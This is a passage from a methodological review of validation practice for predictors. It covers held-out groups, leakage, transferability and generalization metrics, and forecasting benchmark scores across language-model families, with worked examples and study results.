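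For each held-out behavior, the researcher should choose the metric and layer using only the other behaviors, fit the rule to those behaviors, and then forecast the held-out one. The resulting score is a fair estimate of how well the whole procedure performs, including the selection. If the researcher instead chose the layer using all the data and held out behaviors only for the final fit, the held-out outcomes would influence the choice. The selected layer may differ between rounds, which is fine if the layers are near-copies of each other.

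Naming one primary metric in advance is simpler still, and leaves no selection to correct for. Wang and colleagues expanded their set of models in two stages. After seeing the first stage's results, but before the second, they predicted that the correlation between knowledge and avoiding blackmail and leaks across all the models would be between −0.20 and +0.25, and that its interval would exclude the original −0.44. The new estimate of −0.16 fell in that range, but its interval still included −0.44. Because they had written the prediction down, readers can see that only half of it came true. They still call all their analyses exploratory, because their notes had no independent timestamps and they planned later stages after seeing earlier results.

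### When collinearity is harmless

The evidence largely suggests that collinearity matters little when the only goal is good forecasts and new data resemble the old. In Leeuwenberg and colleagues' simulations, collinearity had no visible effect on predictive accuracy with any of the eight methods, even when the median variance inflation factor rose from 5 to 43.

In the earlier example, one set of weights was 0.74 and −0.26, and the other was the reverse. When both metrics are one standard deviation above average, both sets forecast an outcome 0.49 standard deviations above average. When the first metric is one standard deviation above average and the second is one below, the first set forecasts an outcome one standard deviation above average and the second set forecasts one standard deviation below. Metrics with a correlation of 0.95 almost never differ this much, so the data can't show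 which forecast is right.

Cases where two similar metrics disagree may become more common when a prediction rule is applied in a new setting. In *Collinearity in ecological niche modeling*, Feng, Park and colleagues (2019) used climate data to predict where 22 North American carnivores and nine Australian marsupials live. Removing highly correlated climate variables did not significantly change accuracy. Accuracy fell when the correlations between variables differed between the training and test regions, and when the test region's climate was unlike the training region's.

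A similar shift could happen between model families. Similarities at two neighboring layers might be nearly identical in one family but differ in another with a different architecture. Developers can check for this before measuring any behavior by computing the metrics on the new models and comparing the correlations between metrics with those in the original data.

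## Testing on behaviors the predictor has never seen

The correlation of 0.74 in the worked dataset describes four behaviors that the developer has already measured. It does not show how far off a forecast for a fifth behavior would be. Leave-group-out validation estimates this by treating each measured behavior in turn as if it were new:

1. Set aside every observation from one group.
2. Fit the complete forecasting rule to the other groups, including any scaling and any choice between metrics.
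3. Forecast the outcomes of the group set aside.
4. Put the group back and repeat with the next one, until every group has had its turn.
5. Compare all the forecasts with the measured outcomes.

### The worked dataset

A straight line fitted to all twelve runs has an R squared of 0.55, the square of the correlation, 0.74. If the developer sets aside behavior A, the nine remaining runs have an average predictor of 3 and an average outcome of 40 percent. The slope of their line is 120/6.24, or 19.2, so the forecast for a new run with predictor value x is 40 + 19.2(x − 3) percent.

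| Predictor | Forecast (percent) | Measured (percent) | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | −2.3 | 18 | 412 |
| 1.0 | 1.5 | 24 | 505 |
| 1.2 | 5.4 | 18 | 159 |

The squared errors for A add up to 1,076. The same procedure gives 2,038 for B, 2,038 for C and 1,076 for D, for a total of about 6,230. The outcomes' squared deviations from their overall average add up to 5,196, so the held-out R squared is 1 − 6,230/5,196 = −0.20.

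If the developer instead holds out one run at a time, R squared is 0.42. The developer is then still fitting the line to two other runs of the same behavior, with nearly the same predictor values as the held-out run and outcomes within 6 points of its outcome.

The −0.20 comes from comparing the line with a guess of 35 percent, the average over all four behaviors, a convention that papers often leave unstated. A developer who has not yet measured A can't know that average, so the best available guess is the average of B, C and D, which is 40 percent. Guessing the average of the other three for each behavior gives a total squared error of 9,163.

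| Test | R squared against the overall average | R squared against the average of the remaining data |
|---|---|---|
| No data held out | 0.55 | – |
| Single runs held out | 0.42 | 0.51 |
| Whole behaviors held out | −0.20 | 0.32 |

So the line predicts better than the guess a developer could make in practice, but worse than a guess that uses the answer. The two conventions converge as the number of groups grows. Neither figure is strong evidence here, because the slope ranges from 11.2 to 19.2 depending on which behavior is left out.

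### Which split answers which question

The researcher should hold out whatever data the predictor's user will not have, whether that is a single run, all the runs for a behavior or a whole model family.

When a predictor is tested on pairs, either or both members can be new. *SPRINT*, which presents a method for predicting which human proteins interact, cites Park and Marcotte's observation that all such methods did much better on test pairs whose proteins also appeared in the training data. In nearly all the datasets researchers had used for validation, both proteins in a test pair were in the training data. In a large database of human protein pairs, this was true of only 19.2 percent of pairs, while 49.2 percent had one protein in the training data and 31.6 percent had neither.

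The drop can be large. *Multi-level machine learning prediction of protein–protein interactions in Saccharomyces cerevisiae* cites an analysis in which AUROC fell from 0.7–0.8 to 0.5–0.6 when the training and test sets shared no proteins, rather than just no pairs. A method can score well on familiar proteins by learning which ones interact with almost everything. This general tendency to interact is analogous to a target effect in a transfer matrix.

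*Refactor Analysis* (2026) explains that holding out single entries of a table is too easy a test because each entry shares its row and column with entries the rule has already seen. The next table applies this to a transfer matrix with 20 behaviors and 380 off-diagonal entries.

| The forecast is for | Leave out | Entries left for fitting |
|---|---|---|
| A missing pair of known behaviors | That entry | 379 |
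| A new source and known targets | The source's row | 361 |
| A new target and known sources | The target's column | 361 |
| A new source and a new target | Every entry that involves either behavior | 306 |

When the source and target are both new, removing one row and one column is enough if rows and columns represent different things, such as models and tasks. In a transfer matrix, where the same behaviors are both rows and columns, this leaves 343 entries, some of which still show how the new source responds as a target or how the new target acts as a source. If the test is meant to represent behaviors nobody has measured, it has to exclude those entries too.

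A predictor can do well on one of these tests and poorly on another. *A Comparative Study of Pairwise Learning Methods based on Kernel Ridge Regression* (2018) gives the example of a recommender system that works well for new users but poorly for new items. To test all the cases at once, *Oxytrees* (2025) divides the rows and the columns into k parts each, which gives k² blocks in which both the row and the column are new. With k = 5, each fit uses 64 percent of the table.

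*When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) tested a linear classifier that detects malicious prompts from a language model's activations, using 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets. In ordinary cross-validation, where prompts from every dataset appear in both training and test data, AUROC was 0.996. It fell to 0.912 when Fomin held out whole datasets. AUROC fell by 0.08 to 0.165 for classifiers trained on three other language models' activations.

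Part of the explanation is that most of the datasets are entirely malicious or entirely benign, so a classifier can label a prompt correctly by recognizing its dataset. A separate classifier could identify the dataset from the activations 89 percent of the time. But accuracy also fell by an average of 12.5 points on five datasets that mix both kinds of prompt, so this shortcut cannot be the full explanation. *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* (2026) describes a subtler shortcut in essays by language learners. Exams at each level set particular topics, so a model can infer a student's level from the topic without assessing the writing.

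### Leaks that survive the split

Leakage means a forecasting rule has had access to information it would not have in real use. Kapoor and Narayanan's survey *Leakage and the Reproducibility Crisis in ML-based Science* (2022) collected reviews of machine-learning papers from many fields and found leakage in each. Reviewers reported leakage or related errors in all 17 satellite-imaging papers they examined, 21 of 24 papers in one review of medical research, and 11 of 58 software engineering papers. Several kinds of leakage remain even when the researcher holds out whole groups.

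The most common way for information about the held-out behaviors to leak into the predictor is probably a choice made on all the data, such as which layer to read activations from or what threshold to use for calling an answer harmful. If a researcher picks the best of 20 useless metrics on 12 behaviors and only then leaves out one behavior at a time, the held-out R squared will usually be slightly above zero, but it would be clearly negative if the researcher chose the metric again each time without the held-out behavior.

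When comparing the four language models, Fomin used the held-out accuracy itself to choose the layer and token position for each. This probably biases the averages only slightly. On Llama-3.1-8B, the best layer averaged 82.3 percent accuracy, compared with 81.8 percent for the default in Fomin's main results. The choice can matter much more on a single dataset. For one set of harmful requests, moving to a different token raised accuracy from 43 to 65 percent, so a researcher who chose the position separately for each dataset could make the drop look far smaller.

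Rescaling every behavior's outcomes to the same average and spread before splitting the data also leaks information, because it uses the held-out outcomes. *What Do Digital Traces Predict?* includes an analysis of this kind and warns that nobody could have such standardized ratings when making a real forecast. Rescaling the predictor is less serious because it involves no outcomes. It is legitimate if the user will have the predictor values for a whole batch of new cases before forecasting any of them.

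Near-duplicates in different groups are harder to spot. If a study treats flattery and sycophancy as separate behaviors, holding out one leaves the other in the training data. A straight line gains little from this, but a flexible rule can copy the duplicate's outcome. Fomin merged two datasets that used identical system prompts. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (2026), which holds out one type of scenario at a time, trained separate classifiers for the Chinese and English versions so that no translation of a test scenario could appear in training. When the boundaries between behaviors are unclear, a researcher can check whether errors are smaller for held-out behaviors that closely resemble a training behavior.

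### Nested validation

In each round of nested validation, the researcher sets one behavior aside and repeats every choice, including any choice between collinear metrics, using only the remaining behaviors. The researcher scores each candidate layer, metric or threshold with an inner leave-group-out validation among those behaviors, then uses the best one to forecast the behavior set aside.

The same applies to every fitted number, however minor. *An Algorithmic Account of Few-Shot Concept Induction in Language Models* (2026) predicts how a language model completes lists of examples of a concept. For each held-out concept, the researchers refitted both a large matrix of weights and the single parameter that converts scores into probabilities.

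With 20 behaviors and 32 layers, nested validation requires about 12,000 fits. That is easy when each fit is a straight line, but impractical when each fit means fine-tuning a language model. Reserving some behaviors before any development and testing on them once, at the end, takes less compute, but it is less precise because it gives a single estimate from a few behaviors. Neither method removes near-duplicates or corrects for data that was normalized before the split.

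### The split and the score are separate choices

With whole behaviors held out, the twelve forecasts for the worked dataset have an R squared of −0.20. Their correlation with the outcomes is 0.49 when pooled across behaviors, but exactly 0 within behaviors. Holding out whole behaviors therefore doesn't protect against the problems of pooling.

*What Do Digital Traces Predict?* varied both how the data were split and how the forecasts were scored. The data came from 424 students, each of whom completed one or two of four research tasks. The researchers split the observations at random, then by student, and finally by task, with the last test using both a new task and new students. Under the random split, the score was 0.415 when pooled across tasks and 0.015 within tasks. Splitting by student left a similar gap. The pooled and within-task scores used the same forecasts, so the gap came entirely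 from the scoring.

Withholding whole tasks did not consistently lower the correlations within tasks. For the browsing data, none of the 36 comparisons between splits was significant after correction for multiple tests. When features of the written answers were used to forecast general answer quality, the correlation rose to 0.32, which was 0.09 higher than with the random split. The reason for this improvement is unclear. The lack of a general decline is less surprising, because withholding a task prevents a rule from learning how high that task's ratings tend to be, and a within-task correlation ignores that level.

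Performance can still decline if the features that identify good answers differ from task to task. Scores for some forecasts of factual correctness based on sentence embeddings (numerical summaries of a text's meaning) fell from between 0.16 and 0.31 to between −0.01 and 0.10 on withheld tasks. The study can't show which pattern is more typical, because it has only four tasks and its intervals resample students instead of tasks.

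Another scoring choice is whether to average the scores of the held-out groups or pool all the forecasts and compute a single score. *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* averages group scores for its individual results and pools forecasts for its combined plots. Averaging gives each group equal weight and ignores differences between groups, which pooling includes. Pooling is the only option for a held-out group with one observation, but it creates a further problem there.

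### Why the average of the rest predicts backwards

Suppose the developer has no useful predictor and forecasts each new behavior by the average of the others. In the worked dataset, the forecasts for A, B, C and D are 40, 43.3, 26.7 and 30 percent, and the measured averages are 20, 10, 60 and 50. The lowest outcome gets the highest forecast, and the correlation is exactly −1. This happens in any dataset. With G groups of equal size, overall average ȳ and group average ȳⱼ, the forecast is

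(G·ȳ − ȳⱼ) / (G − 1),

which falls in a straight line as ȳⱼ rises.

*Distributional bias compromises leave-one-out cross-validation* (Austin, Pe'er and Korem, 2025) shows that the effect extends to real forecasting methods, because a method that learns little from its inputs predicts close to the average of its training data. On random data, where AUROC should be 0.5, logistic regression averaged only 0.23 in leave-one-out cross-validation. Random forests, which depend less on the training average, reached 0.48. A useless predictor therefore tends to produce a negative held-out correlation, so a negative correlation doesn't show that a predictor works in reverse.

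The bias is smaller for good predictors. In four published medical analyses with AUROCs of about 0.7 to 0.8, correcting it raised the AUROC by only 0.005 to 0.021. But the bias also distorts choices between methods, because it penalizes methods whose predictions stay close to the average. Nested validation does not help, because its outer rounds have the same flaw.

Austin and colleagues propose removing one more training case in each round, chosen to bring the training average back toward the overall average. This correction works fully for yes-or-no outcomes but only partly for continuous ones. If each held-out behavior has several runs, computing the correlation within each behavior avoids the problem, because all forecasts in a round come from the same fitted rule. For R squared, the researcher can use the training average as the baseline, as in the last column of the earlier table.

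### How performance changes with the type of shift

Naik, Nguyen and Singh (2026), in *Predicting Deep Neural Network Training Outcomes from Early Training Telemetry*, forecast the final accuracy of image classifiers from the first five of 15 passes through the training data. The inputs to the forecast include the training error, the noise in the updates, the growth of the network's weights, and settings such as the learning rate. The 23,788 training runs cover six domains, each combining one of three kinds of network with one of two image sets, CIFAR-10 (photographs of animals and vehicles) or Fashion-MNIST (clothing).

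For each domain, the researchers reserved 20 percent of the settings before developing their method. R squared on these reserved settings was between 0.92 and 0.99. They then applied each domain's rule to the other five domains without retraining. The table gives medians over the domain pairs. AUROC measures how well a rule separates the better half of a domain's runs from the worse half.

| What differs from the training data | Pairs | Average error (points of accuracy) | Rank correlation | AUROC (range) |
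|---|---|---|---|---|
| Only the settings | 6 | 3.1 | 0.98 | 0.996 (0.983–0.998) |
| Kind of network | 12 | 8.0 | 0.90 | 0.970 (0.716–0.992) |
| Set of images | 6 | 20.9 | 0.73 | 0.931 (0.869–0.945) |
| Both | 12 | 25.7 | 0.81 | 0.886 (0.810–0.955) |

A rule learned from one set of images is nearly useless for forecasting accuracy on the other, but still good at separating the better runs from the worse ones. Naik and colleagues attribute most of the error to the difference in difficulty between the two sets. For the largest network, ResNet-18, the median accuracy was 66.8 percent on the photographs and 88.6 percent on the clothing. Someone could probably use the transferred rule to decide which runs to stop early, but not to predict whether a run will reach 80 percent, at least without recalibrating it on some finished runs from the new domain.

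The in-domain figures may be somewhat too high. The researchers deliberately sampled many settings near the boundary between success and failure, so some held-out settings are probably close to ones they used for fitting. They suspect this partly explains why R squared was already between 0.84 and 0.97 after a single pass.

### Noisy estimates, odd groups and harsh tests

Leave-group-out validation produces a very uncertain score when a study has few groups, which is the most serious practical objection to it. A random split hides this uncertainty without reducing it. Fomin reports a held-out AUROC of 0.912 with a 95 percent interval of 0.911 to 0.915, calculated as if the 105,000 prompts were independent. But accuracy on the 17 held-out datasets (after the merger) ranged from 42.8 to 99.6 percent. The average was 80.6 percent, and an interval based on the spread between datasets would run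 from about 72 to 89 percent.

Repeating a random split doesn't add groups either. During development, Naik and colleagues averaged ten overlapping splits and widened their intervals to allow for the overlap. Their printed formula multiplies the standard error by √(1 + n(test)/n(train)), or 1.15. The usual version of this correction, by Nadeau and Bengio, also multiplies the ratio n(test)/n(train) by the number of splits, which raises the factor to 2.08. If the researchers used the formula as printed, applying the usual correction would leave their evidence that gradient and weight measurements improve accuracy forecasts unclear in two of the six domains.

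A single odd group can also noticeably change the average. In Naik and colleagues' data, the rule trained on ResNet-18 had an AUROC of only 0.716 when tested on the simplest kind of network with the photographs. Every other change of network gave at least 0.886, including the reverse direction, at 0.935. The researchers have no confirmed explanation. Leaving this pair out would raise the average for a change of network from 0.944 to 0.964, but a user can't know whether the next domain will be another exception. Reporting every group's score and the median is better than dropping the exception after seeing it.

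Whether this test is too harsh depends on whether the user can collect training data from the new dataset before making forecasts. Levy and colleagues forecast how likely a reasoning model is to repeat its answer, and held out each of three datasets in turn. The rank correlations on the unfamiliar datasets were 0.24, 0.01 and 0.12. After further training on the new dataset, they rose to 0.54, 0.44 and 0.19. The lower figures are the relevant ones for a user who needs forecasts immediately. Collecting the training data behind the higher figures meant running the model ten times on each of about 1,275 problems.

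Naik and colleagues' transfer test is also harsher than leave-group-out validation because it trains each rule on one domain instead of on all five domains outside the test domain. A developer with data from several domains would train on all of them and might do better.

The test can also be too easy. Fomin points out that datasets built by similar methods resemble each other more than they resemble real traffic, so holding out whole datasets can still understate how much performance drops in actual use. The same problem arises when one research team has defined, prompted and graded all the behaviors in the same way. Leaving one out tests the predictor on a new behavior, but still with that team's prompts and grader.

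## Transferability and generalization measures whose ranking depends on the test

Researchers in image recognition have tested the same predictors on many combinations of models and datasets. Their results show how often the best predictor in one setup is outperformed in another. A single study of language-model behaviors can rarely show this.

### Scoring a model without fine-tuning it

A transferability metric predicts how accurate a pretrained model will be on a new dataset after fine-tuning, without fine-tuning it. For example, a hospital that wants to classify tissue images could score a hundred public models and fine-tune only the few with the best scores.

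Nguyen, Hassner and colleagues (2020), in *LEEP*, proposed a well-known metric of this kind, the Log Expected Empirical Prediction. It uses the labels that the model already knows, even if they have nothing to do with the new dataset:

1. Run the model on each of the n new images. For image xᵢ, the model gives a probability θ(z, xᵢ) to each of its old labels z.
2. For each old label z and new label y, compute P(y | z), which is the sum of θ(z, xᵢ) over the images with label y, divided by the sum over all images.
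3. Average the log probability of the correct new labels:

LEEP = (1/n) · Σᵢ ln[Σ_z P(yᵢ | z) · θ(z, xᵢ)].

Suppose the new dataset has two images of healthy tissue and two of tumors, and two models have only the labels "cat" and "truck". The first model gives "cat" a probability of 0.9 for healthy tissue and 0.1 for tumors, so its LEEP is −0.20. The second gives "cat" 0.5 for every image, so its LEEP is −0.69, the same as for guessing. Neither label describes tissue, but the first model's outputs distinguish the two kinds, which should make fine-tuning easier. *PACTran* (2022) criticizes LEEP for estimating P(y | z) and scoring it on the same images, which makes LEEP behave more like training error than error on new data.

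Nguyen and colleagues tested LEEP on 200 tasks made from CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes. Each task used 2 to 100 randomly chosen classes, and LEEP's correlation with accuracy was at least 0.94. However, both LEEP and accuracy tend to fall as the number of classes rises. When every task had five classes and 50 images per class, the correlations ranged from 0.40 to 0.80. The smaller datasets also added noise, so the number of classes may not explain the whole drop.

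Agostinelli, Pándy and colleagues tested this more directly in *How stable are Transferability Metrics evaluations?* (2022). They made 100 tasks from each of four datasets, first with varying numbers of classes and then with a fixed number. The table shows the average weighted Kendall's τ, which gives more weight to the top of the ranking.

| Predictor | Number of classes varies | Number of classes fixed |
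|---|---|---|
| GBC (overlap between classes) | 0.90 | 0.54 |
| NLEEP (LEEP with clusters instead of old labels) | 0.88 | 0.53 |
| LEEP | 0.88 | 0.42 |
| Number of classes alone | 0.87 | – |
| H-score (separation between classes) | 0.18 | 0.25 |
| LogME (fit of a linear model to the labels) | −0.78 | 0.46 |

When tasks differ in their number of classes, counting the classes predicts transferability about as well as LEEP does. LogME appears to do worse than chance on these tasks, but it beats LEEP when all tasks have the same number of classes.

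### 715,000 experiments from 443 fine-tuned models

In their main study, Agostinelli and colleagues compared how well the five metrics choose a model for a given dataset. Each experiment combined a pool of source models, a target dataset and a measure of success, and produced a ranking of the metrics. The four measures of success were Pearson correlation, Kendall's τ, weighted Kendall's τ, and the accuracy of the metric's top-ranked model divided by the accuracy of the best model.

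One part of the study covered semantic segmentation, which means labeling every pixel of an image. The team trained the same network on 17 datasets and fine-tuned each resulting model on the other 16. For each target, they formed every possible pool of 11 of the 16 available models, for a total of 297,000 experiments. The other part covered image classification. It used 19 network architectures, nine target datasets and pools of 14 models, for a total of 418,000 experiments.

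They measured setup stability by taking all pairs of experiments that differed in only one component, computing Kendall's τ between the two experiments' rankings of the metrics, and averaging the results.

| What differs between the experiments | Setup stability, segmentation | Setup stability, classification |
|---|---|---|
| Target dataset | 0.23 | 0.62 |
| Measure of success | 0.53 | 0.69 |
| Pool of source models | 0.60 | 0.80 |

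A stability of 0.23 means that, ignoring ties, two experiments with different target datasets put a given pair of metrics in the same order about 62 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. The comparison between components is not entirely fair, because changing the target replaces the whole dataset, while two random pools of 11 models from 16 share between seven and eight models on average. Pools with no models in common would probably have agreed less.

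LogME was the best metric in 56 percent of the segmentation experiments and NLEEP in only 4 percent. In classification, NLEEP was best in 73 percent and LogME in 17 percent, but these shares depended on the measure of success. NLEEP was best in 93 percent of the classification experiments when metrics were judged by Pearson correlation, but in only 30 percent when they were judged by the accuracy of their top-ranked choice, where LogME was best in 53 percent. Agostinelli and colleagues conclude that no metric is best in all scenarios. They recommend varying all three components and aggregating the results, and using tasks with equal numbers of classes when comparing targets.

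Aggregating makes the results less dependent on one arbitrary setup, but it doesn't make the experiments independent. All 715,000 experiments come from 17 × 16 + 19 × 9 = 443 fine-tuned models. If the target dataset alone determined which metric won, LogME's 56 percent would be based on 17 outcomes, with a standard error of 12 percentage points. Treating the 297,000 segmentation experiments as independent would give a standard error of less than 0.1 points. The low stability across targets suggests that the true standard error is much closer to 12 points.

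### Later tests of the same metrics

Kazemi, Rezvani and Baktashmotlagh (2025), in *Benchmarking Transferability*, varied the data on which the source models were trained. Earlier studies had mostly used models trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of photographs. Kazemi and colleagues trained 11 architectures on each of four smaller datasets as well, and compared three existing metrics with one of their own, which measures how much a model's weights change during a short fine-tuning on its own guesses. The table averages their individual results over 10 or 11 target datasets. (It does not use their printed averages because one of them, 0.211 for SFDA with Caltech101, does not match the results behind it.)

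| Source dataset | ETran | SFDA | LogME | Weight change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.52 | 0.46 |
| CIFAR-100 | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.27 | 0.31 |
| Caltech101 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| Caltech256 | 0.42 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.36 |
| Flowers102 | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.28 |
| Average | 0.34 | 0.39 | 0.35 | 0.33 |
| Lowest | 0.14 | 0.29 | 0.21 | 0.25 |

ETran scores highest on ImageNet, the usual test, but has the lowest score of all on CIFAR-100. The metrics have similar average scores, but their lowest scores differ by a factor of two. SFDA appears to have the best average and the best lowest score, although five source datasets and 11 architectures are too few to be confident of that.

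High scores on the usual benchmark may also reflect an easy choice of models. The benchmark has 11 networks, seven of which are different sizes of two designs, ResNet and DenseNet. Singh, Hess and Vanschoren (2025), in *How NOT to benchmark your SITE metric*, ranked the models in the same order for every dataset, with the largest ResNet first. This ranking had an average weighted τ of 0.91 over six datasets, compared with 0.57 for LogME, the best metric. Like the average response of a steering target, the fixed order contains no information about the particular pair. Singh and colleagues chose the order knowing that large models usually rank highest, so an order learned from the other five datasets would be a fairer baseline.

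Removing the four largest models dropped every metric below 0.6 on four of the six datasets. This is consistent with the metrics mainly separating large models from the rest, but with only seven models, the ordinary τ of even an unrelated ranking would have a standard deviation of about 0.32.

There is less evidence for language models, but it supports the same conclusion. Singh and colleagues reprint results from LogME's original tests on six language tasks. LogME ranked the models perfectly on three of the tasks, but each of those included only four models. RoBERTa had the highest accuracy on all six tasks, so always choosing it would have found the best model every time.

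### Medical images and unstable reference rankings

Claßen, Sourget and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of transferability estimation metrics for medical imaging*, found that the best-performing metric can change even when the target dataset stays the same. They used seven metrics, including LEEP, NLEEP, LogME and SFDA, to rank 12 source models for each of eight medical target datasets. The source models had the same architecture, but one was trained on ImageNet and 11 on other medical datasets. They computed every metric on the full training data and on random subsets of 5 to 75 percent of it, with five draws at each size.

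The smallest target, a set of breast ultrasound scans, has 546 training images, so a 5 percent subset has about 27. LogME ranked the model trained on blood cells as the best source in four of the five draws and as the worst in the fifth. LEEP was the most stable metric on small datasets, and ranked the blood-cell model last every time. Rankings from larger subsets agreed more, both because they used more data and because the subsets overlapped, with two random 75 percent subsets sharing three quarters of their images.

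Claßen and colleagues also examined the reference rankings, which come from fine-tuning every model once for accuracy and once for AUROC. For the ultrasound scans, a model trained on colon tissue came second by accuracy and eleventh by AUROC. The test set had only 156 images, and the 12 accuracies have a standard deviation of 3.0 percentage points, which is also the standard error of a single accuracy, so chance could account for most of the ranking. Some of the differences may still be real, because all the models were tested on the same images, which makes chance differences smaller. For blood cells, every model had an AUROC of at least 0.99.

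Small test sets can't explain every reversal. On one set of abdominal scans with 17,778 test images, the colon-tissue model had the highest accuracy and tied for the lowest AUROC. But the two figures come from separate fine-tuning runs, so it would take repeated runs to tell a real conflict between the measures from luck in training.

Agreement between the metrics and the reference rankings was low on all eight targets, for both accuracy and AUROC. Claßen and colleagues attribute this to the medical domain. Their design also removed the easy choice between large and small architectures, so the metrics might have done just as badly on ordinary photographs under the same conditions. No metric can agree closely with a reference ranking that is mostly noise. Simply choosing the ImageNet model worked fairly well when data were scarce. With 5 percent subsets, drawn at random twice for each target,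 it had the highest accuracy in 11 of 16 cases.

### Predicting how well a network generalizes

A similar dispute took place over measures of generalization. The generalization gap is the difference between a network's error on new data and its error on the training data. *Which Model to Transfer?* (Ding, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) lists predicting this gap as a problem related to transferability, but one in which the network stays on the same task. Candidate predictors include the size of the network's weights and its sharpness, which is how much the training error rises when the weights change slightly.

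Jiang, Neyshabur and colleagues (2019), in *Fantastic Generalization Measures and Where to Find Them*, trained more than 10,000 image classifiers and compared 40 such measures. They varied seven settings, including depth, width and learning rate. To avoid the problems of pooling, they formed sets of networks that differed in only one setting and computed Kendall's τ within each set. With ψᵢ for the average over all sets in which only setting i differs, their final score is

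Ψ = (ψ₁ + ψ₂ + … + ψ₇) / 7.

A measure that identified a network's depth perfectly but was otherwise random would have a pooled τ of 0.362 but a Ψ of only 0.11. Sharpness-based measures did best overall, while many measures based on weight size did poorly or correlated negatively with the generalization gap.

Dziugaite, Drouin and colleagues (2020), in *In Search of Robust Measures of Generalization*, objected to the averaging. They argued that a theory of generalization should hold across all the conditions it claims to cover, so its worst result matters most. Their environments are pairs of settings that differ in one respect, such as networks with two and three layers. They trained ten networks at each setting with different random seeds and compared all 100 pairs. If ΔG is the change in the generalization gap and ΔC the change in the measure, the sign error is

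½ · E[1 − sgn(ΔG) · sgn(ΔC)],

where E is the average over pairs and sgn is +1 for an increase and −1 for a decrease. The result is the share of pairs in which the measure predicts the wrong direction.

All 24 measures tested had a sign error of 100 percent in at least one environment, even those that did well on average. For example, some measures based on the size of the weights usually predicted correctly that more training data would narrow the generalization gap, but predicted the opposite for certain small, shallow networks. These cases were rare, so they had little effect on the average error.

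Many of the possible comparisons were uninformative. Changing a network's width barely affected the generalization gap, and when Dziugaite and colleagues removed environments where the difference was within the noise, only 328 of 4,000 width environments remained. Jiang and colleagues did not filter their comparisons this way, so their averages include some whose outcomes are close to random.

The worst case is also a flawed summary because it can only get worse as a study adds environments. If a measure fails completely in 1 percent of independent environments, a study with ten of them has a 10 percent chance of showing a failure, and a study with 300 has a 95 percent chance. The measure would look less reliable in the larger study only because that study tested more environments. Dziugaite and colleagues also report the average and the 90th percentile, and they break the results down by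 setting. For one of the better measures, nearly all the failures after a change in depth came from a single dataset, which is more useful to know than the maximum alone.

Later work has mostly confirmed the instability. Zhang and Louis (2025), in *Position*, trained a large ResNet on pictures of clothing and computed the path norm, which is based on the weights along all routes through the network. With one optimizer (the algorithm that updates the weights), the path norm started near 100,000 and fell steadily as the training set grew. With another optimizer at the same learning rate, it was near 0.1 and both rose and fell, though the network's test error hardly changed. Another measure was less sensitive to training settings but had almost the same value for three datasets of very different difficulty. They want anyone who proposes a measure to test for such failures. They also cite *Fantastic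 Generalization Measures are Nowhere to be Found* (2023) for a more basic limit, that no bound on the error can be uniformly tight for networks with far more weights than training examples.

Some recent studies separate their results by training method. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) does so because the method affects both the measures and the generalization gap. Among networks trained with mixup, which blends pairs of images, sharpness correlates negatively with the gap, although its supporters expect a positive correlation. The paper's own measure correlates positively, but the paper reports the best result over several variants of each measure, which favors measures with more variants. *How Far Can Sharpness and Complexity Jointly Explain Generalization?* (2026) analyzes models that share a dataset, architecture and training algorithm, then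 repeats the analysis on pooled models.

### Reporting results from many setups

A study with many setups should report the full distribution of results for each target dataset, along with the worst case and the number of setups searched to find it. Before calling a bad result a failure, researchers should check that the reference ranking is reliable by repeating the fine-tuning and using enough test images. Comparing the results with the same distribution for a trivial rule, such as a fixed order of models or the number of classes, shows how much of the success required a metric.

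The researcher should compute the interval around a win rate with a node bootstrap rather than by redrawing experiments. In Agostinelli and colleagues' segmentation study, this means redrawing the 17 datasets, each of which is both a source and a target, then rebuilding the pools and recalculating the win rates.

A win rate also doesn't measure how much accuracy is lost when a metric picks the wrong model. Singh and colleagues found that the same difference in LogME scores, 0.09, could correspond to an accuracy gap of 2.5 percent or 0.5 percent on one set of pet photographs. A developer who will fine-tune only one model would learn more from the distribution of accuracy gaps between each metric's top-ranked model and the best model in the pool.

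## Predicting benchmark scores when models come in families

Public leaderboards cover hundreds of language models, so researchers have more data for predicting benchmark scores than for almost any other outcome. But many of these models come in families that share training data and architecture, such as the 7-, 13- and 70-billion-parameter versions of Llama 2. Later models in a family often start from the weights of earlier ones. A forecast can therefore look accurate because it reproduces the score of another model in the same family.

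### Three forecasting tasks

Developers can predict a planned model's benchmark score from its training compute. The usual rule within a family is ln[p/(1 − p)] = α + β log C, where p is accuracy and C is compute. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto point out in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance* (2024) that each family has its own α and β, because developers differ in how much capability they get from the same compute. Suppose the same tenfold increase in compute raises accuracy from 30 to 40 percent in one family and from 50 to 60 percent in another. A straight line fitted to all four models forecasts 60 percent after the next tenfold increase. If the trends continue, the first family will reach 50 percent and the second 70, so the forecast is wrong for both.

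Zeng and Papailiopoulos predict a model's missing benchmark scores from its scores on other benchmarks. To avoid running a whole benchmark, one can also run a small subset of its questions and estimate the full score. *Benchmark Prediction with Sparse and Unpaired Cached Responses* (2026) treats both tasks as a single problem of predicting scores from scattered answers by earlier models.

All three tasks learn a rule from earlier models, so the result depends on which models the researcher holds out. If the test set is a random quarter of the models, a test model from a family of five has at least one relative in the training data about 99.6 percent of the time. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of methods for shortening benchmarks, therefore distinguishes between holding out single models, whole families, later models and whole tasks.

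### Why almost any benchmark predicts any other

Consider a table with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, with every column on a common scale. Principal component analysis finds the weighted combination of columns that captures the most variance, called the first component. If every pair of B benchmarks has a correlation of ρ, the first component's share of the variance is

[1 + (B − 1)ρ] / B.

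Ruan and colleagues analyzed 77 models from 21 families on eight benchmarks and found that the first principal component explained nearly 80 percent of the variance. That share corresponds to a typical correlation of about 0.77 between two benchmarks, so any one benchmark would explain roughly 60 percent of the variance in any other.

Two benchmarks can correlate this strongly simply because larger models do better on both, as with the safety scores that follow capability. Ruan and colleagues found that, within families, the first component rose almost linearly with the logarithm of compute. The size of the component therefore depends on how varied the models are. If the models' scores on one benchmark varied only half as much, a correlation of 0.77 would fall to about 0.52.

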